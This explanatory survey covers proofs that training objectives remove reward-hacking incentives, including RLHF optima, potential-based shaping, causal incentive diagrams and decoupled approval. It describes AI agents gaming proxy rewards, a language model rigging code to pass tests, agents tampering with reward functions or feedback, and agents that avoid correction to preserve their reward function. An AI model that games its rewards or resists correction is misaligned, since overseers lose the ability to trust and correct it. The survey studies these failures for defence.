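# Formal proofs that a training objective removes an incentive, and their track record

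## What a proof that an objective removes an incentive says

Engineers train most modern AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them to raise the score. The score rarely measures exactly what the engineers want, and a system can often raise it in ways nobody intended. For example, a chatbot may get higher ratings by padding its answers or agreeing with the user. Researchers call this reward hacking. Researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend), and in machine learning more widely, sometimes respond by changing the score and then proving mathematically that a particular trick no longer raises it.

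Such proofs use a few common terms. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions, usually by assigning them probabilities. The objective is the quantity that training tries to increase. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the measurable substitute that training uses. A shortcut is a way to score well on the proxy reward without doing what the designers want.

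*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and cares equally about each. The true reward is therefore one point per clean room. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic and stopping scores 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A behaviour is incentivised when it raises the objective, so the robot has no incentive to clean the bedroom or kitchen and can take the shortcut of stopping after the attic.

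### Rewards learned from human judgements

Many of the proofs concern language models and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's judgements into a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples. The model then writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people pick the better answer in each pair. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people picked tend to score higher. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

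The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It puts the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, for prompt x, at

exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))],

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points means 88%. So if people pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, a well-fitted reward model will add about a point for the extra length, whether or not anyone wanted that.

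Training on the reward alone could carry the policy far from the kind of answers that people judged, into territory where the reward model's numbers mean little. The standard objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost on moving away from the starting policy:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting policy. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive when they differ. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes π for differing from π₀.

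This objective has an exact best policy, which is the starting policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(q/π₀) + β log Z. Put that into the objective and the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves the average of β log Z minus β · KL(π ‖ q). The first part does not depend on π. The second part costs nothing when π equals q and something otherwise, so q is the only maximiser. Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. It is also older than language models: *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points to the same expression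 in statistical physics and control theory.

Suppose padding is a shortcut that earns one extra point from the reward model, the starting policy is equally likely to give a short or a padded version of a good answer, and β is 0.5. By the formula, the best policy then favours the padded version by e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so 88% of these answers are padded. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Removing the incentive, so that padding earns nothing extra, returns the odds to the starting policy's 1 to 1, and half the answers are still padded.

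*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common training method. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces each according to how its reward compares with the group, so it doesn't need a separate network to estimate the baseline. Some GRPO training omits the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for mathematical problems with tool use. In that case, the closed-form optimum above no longer describes the target.

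### Three kinds of claim

"This objective removes the incentive" can mean at least three things, and the proofs differ accordingly.

Such a proof can be a claim about the best possible policy. In the padding calculation, for example, we write down the optimum and check whether the shortcut gets any extra probability there. This kind of theorem describes the optimum exactly, but not how training approaches it. Computing Z(x) means summing over every possible answer, which takes far too much computation, so real training only approximates q and may stop well short of it.

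The proof can be a claim about the expected training update. Training changes a policy in small steps, each computed from a sample of outputs, and a theorem may show that the average step does not make the shortcut more likely. This is closer to what happens in actual training, but it holds only for one step from one policy. It can also fail when the claim about the optimum is true. If a model's correct answers happen to be its long ones, a reward for correctness alone may lengthen its answers for a while, even though the best policy under that reward gains nothing from length.

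A proof can also make a claim about what a causal graph gives an agent reason to control. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and rewards. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it would gain or lose were its decision able to affect X separately from everything else the decision affects. For a single decision, the paper proves that a graph allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward. Removing every such path therefore removes the incentive, whatever numbers are attached to the graph. The paper's example is a content recommender whose designers do not want it to manipulate users' opinions for clicks. They redesign it to earn reward for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, so changing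 the user's opinions no longer affects the reward. The method is general, but it requires a correct graph and cannot compare a strong incentive with a weak one.

### What the absence of an incentive leaves open

Even a correct claim of any of these kinds is not enough to predict behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes three conditions that people tend to confuse. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour more often than chance.

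Suppose designers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks. If some users are easier to predict than others, this objective creates an incentive to drive the unpredictable ones away. The incentive stays hidden if the learning algorithm gets no information about how its recommendations change the audience. Even with that information, the algorithm may not pursue the incentive, because the strategy is too hard to learn or because other improvements raise the score more. Krueger and colleagues observe that designers in practice often hide incentives rather than remove them, which is a weaker protection because a change to the learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive. A proof that the incentive is absent would still hold after such a change, provided that its premises do.

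"No incentive to do X" also differs from "will not do X" and from "has an incentive to avoid X". *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates both differences with a toy problem. An agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path yields a reward of 1. The short path yields 10, but a person is standing on it, whom the agent can barge into the river. An ordinary reward-maximiser barges and collects 10. The researchers then calculate the reward as if the person had stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Barging now gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

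Farquhar and colleagues next give the agent a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. It sometimes barges the person into the river by accident, then takes the short path and collects the reward of 10. The agent has no incentive to barge, but also none to keep the person dry. They think this is often what designers want, because an agent with an incentive to preserve people's opinions, for example, would have a reason to shield them from good arguments.

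A system can still cause an effect after its incentive to do so is removed. When Farquhar and colleagues removed a simulated recommender's incentive to shift users' preferences, the preferences still drifted, though more slowly. Completely random recommendations also shifted them, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the thing it would have influenced is stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to have bad side effects on it. Stability is an additional premise, and Farquhar and colleagues say it is hard to prove.

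Training can make a model take a shortcut more often even when none of the rewarded answers used it. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong, and told it to pass the tests at any cost. The model rigged its code to suit a test 28% of the time. The researchers threw out every rigged solution, deleted the instruction from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions. It then rigged its code more often than before on new problems of the same type. Half of the honest solutions had come with reasoning that mentioned the tests, and training reinforced that reasoning along with the code. When the researchers trained on the unmodified prompts, hacking fell, so the effect depends on an artificial mismatch between the prompts used to generate the solutions and those used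 in training. They say the effect is almost certainly not why frontier models hack rewards.

### Why most proofs name one shortcut

Skalse and colleagues proved that it is nearly impossible to have a proxy reward with no shortcuts. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

The attic-only proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is hackable only if the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Without randomness, a plan that scores higher on this proxy is never worse for the owner. With randomness, the robot can clean the attic with probability one half and otherwise clean nothing, which earns an expected 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the plan with the higher proxy score is worse for the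 owner.

Over the set of all stochastic policies, the theorem shows that a proxy is unhackable only if it is equivalent to the true reward, ranking every policy the same way, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The intuition is easiest for policies that can remember the past. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Then one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two gives a mixture, and varying the weight gives a scale of mixtures from worst to best. Any other policy has a place on this scale under each reward. If the two places differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So the places always coincide, and the rewards are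 equivalent.

Policies that look only at the current state need another argument, because tossing one coin at the start is not the same as tossing a coin at every step. The value of such a policy is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If policies can vary freely, some small change raises the value under one reward function and lowers it under the other, unless the two sets of weights point in the same direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem from a more general argument about such directions. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not rule out such a change, since these policies can still vary.

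The result is limited to finite environments with rewards that depend only on the current step. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist. Their definition counts a proxy as hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find it, so they note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

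Weaker definitions of reward hacking leave more room for such proofs. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) considers a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an ordinary base policy. It counts optimising that proxy as hacking only if the result earns less true reward than the base policy. Under that definition, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) can prove that a repaired proxy is not hackable.

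Most proofs address a single shortcut, such as length, agreement with the user or tampering with the feedback, and show that the objective does not reward it. This is easier to formalise than ruling out every shortcut, because the proof needs only a definite variable and not a full specification of good behaviour. But the rest of the proxy stays the same. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove from five axioms that an optimised agent will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation does not cover. If this result is right, removing the incentive for one shortcut still leaves incentives for related ones.

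### Four outcomes

Two more terms are necessary to judge how a proof has fared. A premise is an assumption that the proof needs for its conclusion to follow. A residual exploit is undue reward that a system still gains through the targeted shortcut, or a close substitute, after designers apply the objective that was meant to remove it. A proof can then have one of four outcomes:

- Disproved: the proof is wrong. Its conclusion does not follow even where every stated premise holds.
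- Premise failed: the theorem is right, but a residual exploit appeared in a setting where one of its premises did not hold.
- Held when tested: someone trained or ran a system on the objective, looked for the shortcut, and found no residual exploit.
- Untested: nobody has reported a test that could have shown one.

A disproof can be minor. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, for example, found that the theorem of Skalse and colleagues on finite policy sets fails in a degenerate case, and repaired it with one extra condition. "Held when tested" also needs careful interpretation, because a learner can miss a shortcut through lack of capacity, lack of training or luck. The test is most informative when the same learner finds the shortcut after training on the uncorrected objective.

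## Extra rewards that cancel out over time

An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for thousands of steps before it has anything to learn from. Designers therefore often add small rewards for progress along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. However, the agent may be able to collect these added rewards repeatedly without finishing the task.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal.

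Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a short row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. With an added bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction, the agent earns 2 points for a step forward and still loses 1 for a step back, so it gains a point every two steps by moving back and forth. If it can continue forever, it will earn more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

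### The theorem and its derivation

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot be farmed in this way. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

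The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less. The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with and without the extra reward, however well or badly the potentials are chosen.

To see why, follow the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The discounted sum of its extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

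The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts that. After N steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γᴺΦ(s_N) remain. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the second term goes to zero as N grows. The remaining −Φ(s₀) depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the shaped reward is equivalent to the original one, so it belongs to the small class of substitutes that can be unhackable under their theorem.

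Suppose γ is 0.9, a camp has potential 0 and a hilltop has potential 10. Going from the camp to the hilltop earns 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Coming back earns 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but one step later, so it counts as −9 and the round trip earns nothing. Staying on the hilltop doesn't help either. Each step there earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the discounted total of staying forever is −10, or −9 as measured from the camp, which cancels the 9 earned by going out.

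Without the discount in the formula, the extra reward would be the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent would gain 10 points going out and lose 10 coming back, but the later loss would be discounted to 9, so every loop would leave the agent a point ahead.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change without this form, other than rescaling the original reward, may make a suboptimal policy look best. The theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the policies that are optimal under the original reward, so if that reward is a proxy with shortcuts, shaping leaves them all in place.

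### Episodes that end and potentials that change

The derivation assumes the process never ends, but engineers usually stop each training episode when the agent reaches a goal or runs out of time. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) then does not vanish. If the episode in the example stops at the hilltop, the agent keeps its 9 points and never loses any for staying there.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can change the best policy. From a state with potential 0, an agent can enter one of two goals that each end the episode. The first gives no reward but has potential 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the first becomes the better choice whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as it nearly always does in practice.

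The remedy is to count the potential as zero in whatever state an episode ends, even if it ends because time ran out. The two goals are then worth 0 and 100 again. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the extra reward on the final step instead, but then the potentials of the states just before the goals cause the same problem.

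Potentials can also change during training, for example when a program updates its guesses about which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the potentials never need to settle, provided that the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent visits it. Some researchers had thought that the agent could not settle until the potentials did. The sum still telescopes, and the value of each action in state s at time t falls by Φ(s, t), which changes over time but is the same for every action available at that moment, so the best action remains the best. The proof assumes that the agent chooses between actions by their relative values, as most learning algorithms do. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on both results to keep improving its potentials throughout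 training.

### A mistaken extension to arbitrary advice

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to score states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials Φ(s, a) that depend on the action as well as the state. But these potentials are awkward to set by hand. If an expert gives a recommended action potential 1 and everything else 0, taking that action earns an extra reward of 0 − 1 = −1, so the formula penalises the action the expert recommended.

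Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed to learn the potentials instead. The expert writes any reward function A(s, a) as advice. Alongside its main task, the agent learns a second value function Φ from the negative of that advice. Once learned, Φ satisfies, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). So the shaping formula pays out exactly the expert's advice, on average, while still having the form of a difference in potentials.

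They proved the guarantee using the telescoping sum. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and let Q′(s, a) be the same value with shaping. They derived Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. The agent should therefore add Φ₀ back before choosing, to recover the true ranking of actions. If Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent can pick the action with the highest shaped value.

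In one experiment, they advised an agent to move right or down in a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the far corner. When they added this advice directly to the reward, the bicycle problem recurred, and the agent got worse with training as it discovered a cycle. With the learned potentials, the agent reached the goal and learned faster than one without advice. The method also did better than the alternatives at balancing a pole on a cart. The advice was helpful in both tasks, so the experiments didn't test whether misleading advice would do lasting damage.

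Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error; Harutyunyan was one of the co-authors. When the agent chooses an action at time t, the telescoping sum starts at time t, and so the term left over is the current potential:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a).

The initial potential Φ₀ is correct only for the first state and action the agent encounters. Later, Φₜ is no longer zero and differs between actions, so the action with the highest shaped value can be the wrong one. Devlin and Kudenko's proof still holds when potentials change because its leftover term is the same for every action, which is not the case here.

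Once Φ has settled, it equals minus the discounted total of future advice. Subtracting it from the true value adds that advice back in, so the uncorrected agent ends up with the same values as if the designer had simply added the advice to the reward. This agrees with the converse result of Ng and colleagues, under which a method that faithfully delivers arbitrary advice as reward should be able to change the optimal policy. In the 2015 grid experiment the agent did avoid the cycle, but the runs lasted 100 episodes with a shrinking learning rate, so they are weak evidence of how it would eventually have behaved.

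Behboudian and colleagues' counterexample uses a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3, and bad advice that adds a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. An agent on a square next to the goal gets 1 for stepping in. If it steps away instead, it gets 1 from the advice, and it can return and step away again every two steps. Repeating this forever gives a total of 1 + 0.09 + 0.0081 + …, or about 1.1, which is slightly more than the agent gets for finishing.

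Over 50 runs, an ordinary agent without advice learned the optimal policy, but the agent using the 2015 method did not. Raising the initial rate of random exploration from 10% to 30% or 50% made no difference. When the researchers added Φₜ back before each choice, the agent found the optimal policy despite the bad advice.

This correction restored the guarantee, but with good advice on the same grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that good advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The agent adds back the latest value, which is more negative than the values used in its earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the recommended actions.

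Their proposed repair, policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns Q from the true reward and Φ from the negated advice, and picks the action that maximises Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a). The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero, after which the agent is an ordinary learner. In the small grid, the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task, this agent found the optimal policy despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than an agent without advice. But the guarantee now comes from eventually ignoring the advice, so someone has to decide how quickly to do that. On the small grid, the researchers got the best results by fading the advice over 5 episodes when it was bad and 50 when it was good, so choosing the best schedule requires knowing whether the advice is good. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice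 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also criticises fixed schedules because they waste training on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon.

### Potential-based rewards in language-model training

Several groups in 2026 used potentials to give language models feedback on intermediate steps, because a reward for the final answer alone doesn't indicate which part of a long solution helped. Most of this work applies the theorem without fully meeting its assumptions.

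*SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's mathematical reasoning into segments. At each boundary, it makes the model answer immediately several times and uses the share of correct answers as the potential. Each segment is rewarded for the final result and for the change in potential, but the discount falls from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. This favours short solutions but gives up invariance. The paper instead proves a weaker property, that correct solutions always earn more in total than incorrect ones. Compared with GRPO on the final answer alone, the method raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points on three models and cut the number of tokens by 23% to 32%. These gains are useful, but they don't test the invariance theorem, because the method changes the optimum on purpose.

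Ai and colleagues also criticise the progress bonus in an earlier method called MRT, which compares the final outcome with the potential at the current step. A model that reasons its way into a hopeless position and then recovers gets a larger bonus than one that was never in trouble, much as the bicycle could earn more by first riding away. This incentive seems real in theory, but in their own benchmark results, models trained with MRT gave answers 14% to 24% shorter than those trained with GRPO, at similar or better accuracy, so any detours did not show up as longer solutions.

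*TACO* (2026) rewards a model's use of tools by the change in potential between two points in its work. It describes its theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because GRPO normalises rewards across a group of answers and the potential only approximates the value of a state. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for language-model agents, proves invariance for finite episodes with a final potential of zero. Its experiments set every potential to zero, so they do not test shaping.

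Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, come closest to a direct test. Their agent takes a penalty to consult unreliable tools before guessing a hidden answer, and the task is simple enough that the best policy can be computed exactly. They prove that step-by-step rewards are safe if and only if every action that is best under those rewards is also best for the final outcome. Potential-based shaping meets this condition, and they use it as a control. Models trained on different rewards made different decisions, and bringing the step rewards closer to the outcome's ranking of actions shifted the decisions accordingly. The differences persisted in a pretrained language model. This is good evidence that the ranking of actions matters in practice, though a small tool-choice task gives a model few chances to find an unexpected loop.

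Many designers don't use potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards that language models write for other agents, and points out that these have no guarantee of invariance. Bonuses given at every step can make it worthwhile for an agent to delay finishing, the problem Randløv and Alstrøm ran into in 1998.

### Verdicts on the theorem and the extension

The theorem of Ng and colleagues is correct, but its recorded outcome is "premise failed". Grześ's example with two goals shows a residual exploit. It appears when an episode ends at a state with non-zero potential, and the designer can remove it by setting that potential to zero. The guarantee remains largely untested for language models, whose training rarely meets the premises exactly.

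The 2015 extension to arbitrary advice has been disproved. An agent that followed the stated procedure, with potentials starting at zero, could still learn to avoid the goal.

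## Removing the incentive to tamper with feedback

The shaping theorem assumes that the agent receives whatever reward the designer's formula gives. In practice computers, people and sensors produce the reward, and an agent that can act on them may find it easier to change the reward than to do the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, a revision of a 2019 paper, analyse this problem and the designs that might prevent it. An agent can tamper with:

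- The reward function. The agent changes the program that computes its reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.
- The people who give feedback. If designers train the reward function on human judgements, the agent can influence those judgements. An assistant rewarded for user satisfaction might shift its user towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.
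- The inputs. The agent leaves the program and the people alone but falsifies what the program receives. A self-driving car might exploit a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination.

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses the same division. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the program and with the people as one problem, because both change which reward function is used. Tampering is narrower than reward hacking. For example, the cleaning robot that stops after the attic exploits a badly chosen reward, but it doesn't interfere with how that reward is calculated.

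### Finding the incentive on a causal graph

In a causal influence diagram, a solid arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use the example of an app that recommends a daily calorie intake to improve its user's fitness. The app can't observe physical activity, but it can see a step count:

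physical activity → step count ⇢ recommendation → fitness

physical activity → fitness

*Agent Incentives* proved that a control incentive is possible only on a variable that lies on a directed path from the decision to a reward. The app has no incentive to control the user's physical activity because no arrow leads to it from the recommendation, even though more exercise might well improve the user's fitness. If the developers also let the app send exercise reminders, that would add such an arrow, and the incentive could appear.

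For one half of the proof, suppose we change the variable X exactly as some decision would, and hold fixed everything else that the decision affects. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X stays the same. If no path runs from X to the reward, then X changes but the reward doesn't. Either way, the expected reward is unchanged, so there is no incentive. For the other half, *Agent Incentives* shows that any graph with a path from the decision through X to the reward can be given numbers that make the incentive exist. With other numbers it may not exist, so a graph can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present.

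For an agent that can reach its own reward function, the diagram contains two paths:

action → state of the world → reward

action → reward function → reward

Designers want the agent to earn reward only by doing the task. Everitt and colleagues use a small grid containing rocks and diamonds to show how it could instead earn reward by changing how reward is calculated. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the reward program starts with weights that favour rocks. If the agent passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the weights. Two other squares let the agent flip the weights itself. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both weights to +1 and collects all the rocks and diamonds.

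### Judging plans by the present reward function

The main remedy is to evaluate every future state with the reward function in force now. Write rₖ for the reward function at time k and s for the states the agent expects to reach. An ordinary agent at time k maximises

rₖ₊₁(sₖ₊₁) + rₖ₊₂(sₖ₊₂) + …

and the redesigned agent maximises

rₖ(sₖ₊₁) + rₖ(sₖ₊₂) + …

The function rₖ was in place before the agent chose its action, so the action can't affect it. This removes the arrow from future reward functions to the reward, so the agent no longer gains anything by setting both weights to +1. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

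A longer path remains. If the reward function changes tomorrow, the agent will act differently tomorrow, and today's function may score those actions poorly:

action → future reward function → future action → future state → reward

An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its reward function. In the grid, it avoids the user, leaves the weights alone and gathers rocks. It doesn't corrupt its reward function, but it also prevents the designers from correcting it.

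Designers can cut this path too by making the agent plan as if its future self will keep using today's reward function, even when that is false. Work on making agents indifferent to being switched off uses the same technique. In the grid, this agent has no reason to avoid the user or to visit the weights. It passes the user on its way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. However, it also won't protect its reward function from accidents.

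The proof for this second agent requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score states of the world, not the reward function. The first premise could easily fail. If other people can read an agent's reward function, for example, the agent may gain by changing it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The proof for the agent that plans for its own future changes also requires that the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might tamper to learn from the user's reaction.

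These results describe ideal planners. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents and tests a learning agent built on the same principle. When the agent receives a reward that its reward model did not predict, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current reward estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

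They ran this agent ten times on each of four grid tasks and three simulated control tasks. One task was a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes a rock appear to be worth +10 instead of −1. The ordinary learner exploited the flaws in these tasks, while the modified agent did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The modified agent had to start from experience free of hacking, and in one of the grid tasks, it did no better than the ordinary learner without that preparation.

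A simpler version, which froze a reward model after the preparation and dropped the check, matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors. An agent judged by a fixed reward function has no incentive to change the function, but it can still gain by exploiting the function's errors. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

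In another task, an agent waters tomatoes and can step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The check worked only when the researchers gave it a model of the garden's true state. This fits the theory, which treats false inputs as a separate problem. The guarantee against tampering with the reward function itself held when tested, though only in small simulations and with a learned approximation of the planner in the proof.

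### Other places to cut

Some designs let the agent anticipate corrections to its reward function but give it no reason to steer them. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. The agent's actions cannot change the intended reward function, so it has no incentive to manipulate feedback for that purpose. It does have an incentive to get more informative feedback, which is usually desirable but could extend to interrogating the user by force. The designer must also specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

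Another design uses the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen diamonds, so it gathers them. Its real actions can't affect this hypothetical reward function, which removes the causal path that gave it an incentive to tamper with the feedback. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the hypothetical case, and predicting the hypothetical case can take a lot of computation.

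Neither design stops an agent from falsifying inputs. In a variant of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some fixed plan reliably does the task, some reward function based on the full history of actions and observations avoids the problem. That function rewards the agent only for following the plan, but a designer who knows the plan could program it directly.

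Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy, which is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has just covered its camera with pictures of diamonds still has the information that they are pictures. This removes the path from the action through the camera to the reward. The agent could then gain by changing how it forms beliefs, so it must also plan as if it will keep forming them the way it does now. Someone also has to write a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are the internal numbers of a neural network.

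### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a different kind of feedback, in which a supervisor gives each action an approval score for how good it is, including its expected later effects. Because the score already covers the future, the agent maximises it one step at a time, which removes the incentive to set up future chances to tamper. But training still reinforces any single action that both tampers and raises its own score.

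A supervisor could prevent this by scoring each proposed action before the agent takes it, since the action can't corrupt a score that already exists. But the agent would then have to wait for a score at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and the supervisor scores the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely according to that score.

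The proof needs a premise about what tampering does. Let δ(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of action k in state s, and let s′ be the state that results from the action actually taken. The premise is that the agent observes

δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where c(s′) is the amount that tampering adds. It may be large and may depend on what the agent did, but it can't depend on which action the supervisor is judging. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. If tampering could replace every score with the same constant, the agent would have nothing to learn from.

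Policy-gradient training changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to the observed score times ∇log π(k | s). This last factor, the score function, is the direction in parameter space that makes k more likely. The average update is therefore

E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′) ∇log π(k | s)].

The first term is the update the agent would get from uncorrupted approval. In the second, c(s′) depends on the action taken and ∇log π(k | s) depends on the action judged. The agent drew them independently, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

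E[c(s′)] · E[∇log π(k | s)].

The average score function is always zero. It is the sum over actions of π(k | s) · ∇log π(k | s), and each term equals ∇π(k | s) because ∇log π = ∇π/π. The sum is therefore the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1. The second term vanishes, so the average update is exactly what it would have been without tampering (Proposition 7 of the paper).

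The proposition is about the expected training update, and it holds for any policy and any size of corruption. It doesn't cover the noise in individual updates, which large corruptions increase. It also doesn't ensure that training reaches the best policy, since a neural network can get stuck at a worse one even with perfect feedback.

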